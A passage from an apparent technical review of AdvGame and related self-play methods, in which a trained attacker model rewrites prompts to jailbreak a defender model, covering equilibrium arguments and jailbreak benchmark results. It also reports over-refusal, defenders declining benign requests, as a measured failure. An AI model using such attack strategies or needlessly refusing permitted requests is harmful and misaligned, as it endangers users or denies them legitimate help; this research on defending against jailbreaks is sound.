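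A small departure from a zero-sum reward may change little. In *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), the attacker's payoff is $U+C$ and the defender's is $-U+C$, where $C$ is a shared term. If $C$ never varies by more than $\Delta$ and neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, then neither could gain more than $\varepsilon+\Delta$ by deviating in the zero-sum game without $C$. In AdvGame, both players do badly when the answer is gibberish, which makes the shared term large in magnitude, so this bound is loose in the case that prompted the swap.

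The swapped reward also describes real users only partly. People who make harmful requests want useful answers, just as spammers want their mail delivered. But people with benign requests want answers too, like the legitimate senders in the spam game, who share the learner's interests. AdvGame instead trains an attacker to get benign requests refused, the opposite of what these users want, as a way of finding and correcting needless refusals.

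### Where the uniqueness argument applies

Paulus and colleagues also argue that their game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Each player's objective is its reward minus a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for moving away from an initial reference model. If the reward $R$ depends only on the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$, the best defender is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

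The defender sees the prompt before answering, so it can find its best response to each prompt separately, however often the attacker sends that prompt. The attacker then faces a fixed defender, and its own penalty gives it a single best policy too. Because the defender's best policy doesn't depend on the attacker, the argument doesn't require a limit on the players' influence on each other, unlike the uniqueness theorem for Nash prediction games.

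This independence does not hold in AdvGame itself, because the judge knows whether the original request was harmful but the defender sees only the rewritten prompt. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the best answer depends on the original request, which the defender has to infer.

Suppose an ambiguous prompt comes from a harmful request with probability $h$. Complying scores 1 if the request was benign and 0 otherwise, and deflecting scores the reverse. Complying then has an average advantage of $1-2h$. If the reference model does each half the time and $\beta=0.5$, the best defender complies with probability

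$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1-2h)/0.5}}.$$

This is 77% when $h=0.2$ and 23% when $h=0.8$. The attacker controls $h$ through the requests it rewrites this way, so the defender's best policy depends on the attacker's after all. There may still be only one equilibrium, but the two-step argument doesn't prove it.

The argument also assumes that the defender is a table with a separate entry for every prompt. A neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, so a change that improves one answer may worsen another. Its best weights are a compromise that depends on how often the attacker sends each prompt. The objective is generally not concave in the weights, so training may stop at different solutions even against a fixed attacker.

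The defender answers last within a conversation, but its developers fix the weights before real attackers write their prompts. A released model therefore also resembles a Stackelberg leader.

Newer papers have the same gap between the tabular and neural-network settings. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) prove that the equilibrium is unique for a class of regularised finite Stackelberg games, but their convergence result covers only the tabular version of their algorithm, not the neural-network version. Wen and colleagues assume a unique equilibrium. *DACE* (2026), which builds on the game in *MAGIC*, describes how training departs from the theory, with the attacker settling on a few successful strategies and the defender forgetting how to resist earlier ones.

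### Safety and usefulness in small models

Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame on Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The table shows their results for Qwen. The first four rows give the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded, so lower is better. In the last two rows, higher is better. The "simpler AdvGame" column shows results for a version in which the judge scores each answer separately. In the full version, the judge compares pairs of answers, and a running average of each model's weights is used to generate the training conversations.

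| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | Simpler AdvGame | Full AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 14.9 | 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful | 69.6 | 41.1 | 22.3 | 8.5 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6 | 22.0 | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| WildJailbreak, benign requests answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 |
| Arena-Hard, quality of answers | 55.5 | 52.2 | 51.5 | 61.3 |

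Full AdvGame was much safer than Self-RedTeam in all four tests and gave better answers on Arena-Hard, though it refused a few more benign requests. Two automated attackers that adapted to the model and wrote in ordinary language succeeded 45% and 49% of the time against the original model, but only 7% and 10% against AdvGame. Attacks in unreadable text, which AdvGame isn't designed to resist, succeeded slightly more often against it than against Self-RedTeam (25% versus 23%).

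These results don't show that the non-zero-sum reward caused the improvement, because Paulus and colleagues didn't test AdvGame with a negated reward and everything else unchanged. The closest comparison, between Self-RedTeam and the simpler AdvGame, changes the reward and also separates the two models. Together, these changes account for at most 1.9 of the 12.1 points between Self-RedTeam and full AdvGame on HarmBench, and at most 18.8 of the 32.6 points on harmful WildJailbreak prompts.

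Details of training also had large effects. The success rate on HarmBench rose from 4.7% to 19.9%, higher than Self-RedTeam's, when Paulus and colleagues stopped averaging the weights, and to 14.1% when the judge scored answers separately. Training the attacker only to follow the required format raised the rate to just 5.1%, but nearly doubled it on WildJailbreak, from 8.5% to 16.6%.

The methods also differed greatly in computing resources and judge size. Each AdvGame run could use 16 processors for up to 48 hours, or 768 processor-hours. Liu and colleagues used four processors of the same type for two to four hours, or 8 to 16 processor-hours. AdvGame's judge for Qwen had 32 billion parameters, while Self-RedTeam's had 7 billion.

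On Llama, AdvGame reduced the attack success rate on HarmBench from 25.0% to 7.4%, but the share of benign WildJailbreak requests that the model answered also fell, from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues attribute the drop in benign answers to a weaker attacker that wrote too few difficult benign prompts. The Self-RedTeam model they trained for comparison answered 72.8%. But in Liu and colleagues' own experiments, a Llama model trained with Self-RedTeam answered 93.6%, so the comparison may understate what Self-RedTeam can do.

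Two earlier defences that don't train an attacking language model did about as well as AdvGame on HarmBench, where attacks against them succeeded 7.0% and 7.3% of the time. On DAN, attacks succeeded 1% of the time or less against these defences, compared with 42% against AdvGame. AdvGame was more useful, scoring 41.0 on Arena-Hard, compared with 20.7 and 22.1 for the other two. Those defences used the slightly older Llama 3, so the comparison is less exact.

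Some later results suggest that a zero-sum reward isn't necessarily a handicap. Wen and colleagues keep a zero-sum reward for safety but train separate models, and they report better defence rates in tests that include Self-RedTeam as a baseline. They also train their attacker on examples before the game starts, so this experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of separate models either. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that its Qwen defender matches an AdvGame defender of the same size on HarmBench and WildGuardTest but does worse on the other two tests. It uses the same type of learning algorithm as the simpler version of AdvGame, which suggests that better tuning could have improved that version. Using an attacker with 14 billion parameters instead of 7 billion also produced a more robust defender.

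Researchers have since applied self-play to much larger models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that started from GPT-5.5 and trained against a series of earlier defenders. Its training took roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning for recent GPT-5 models.
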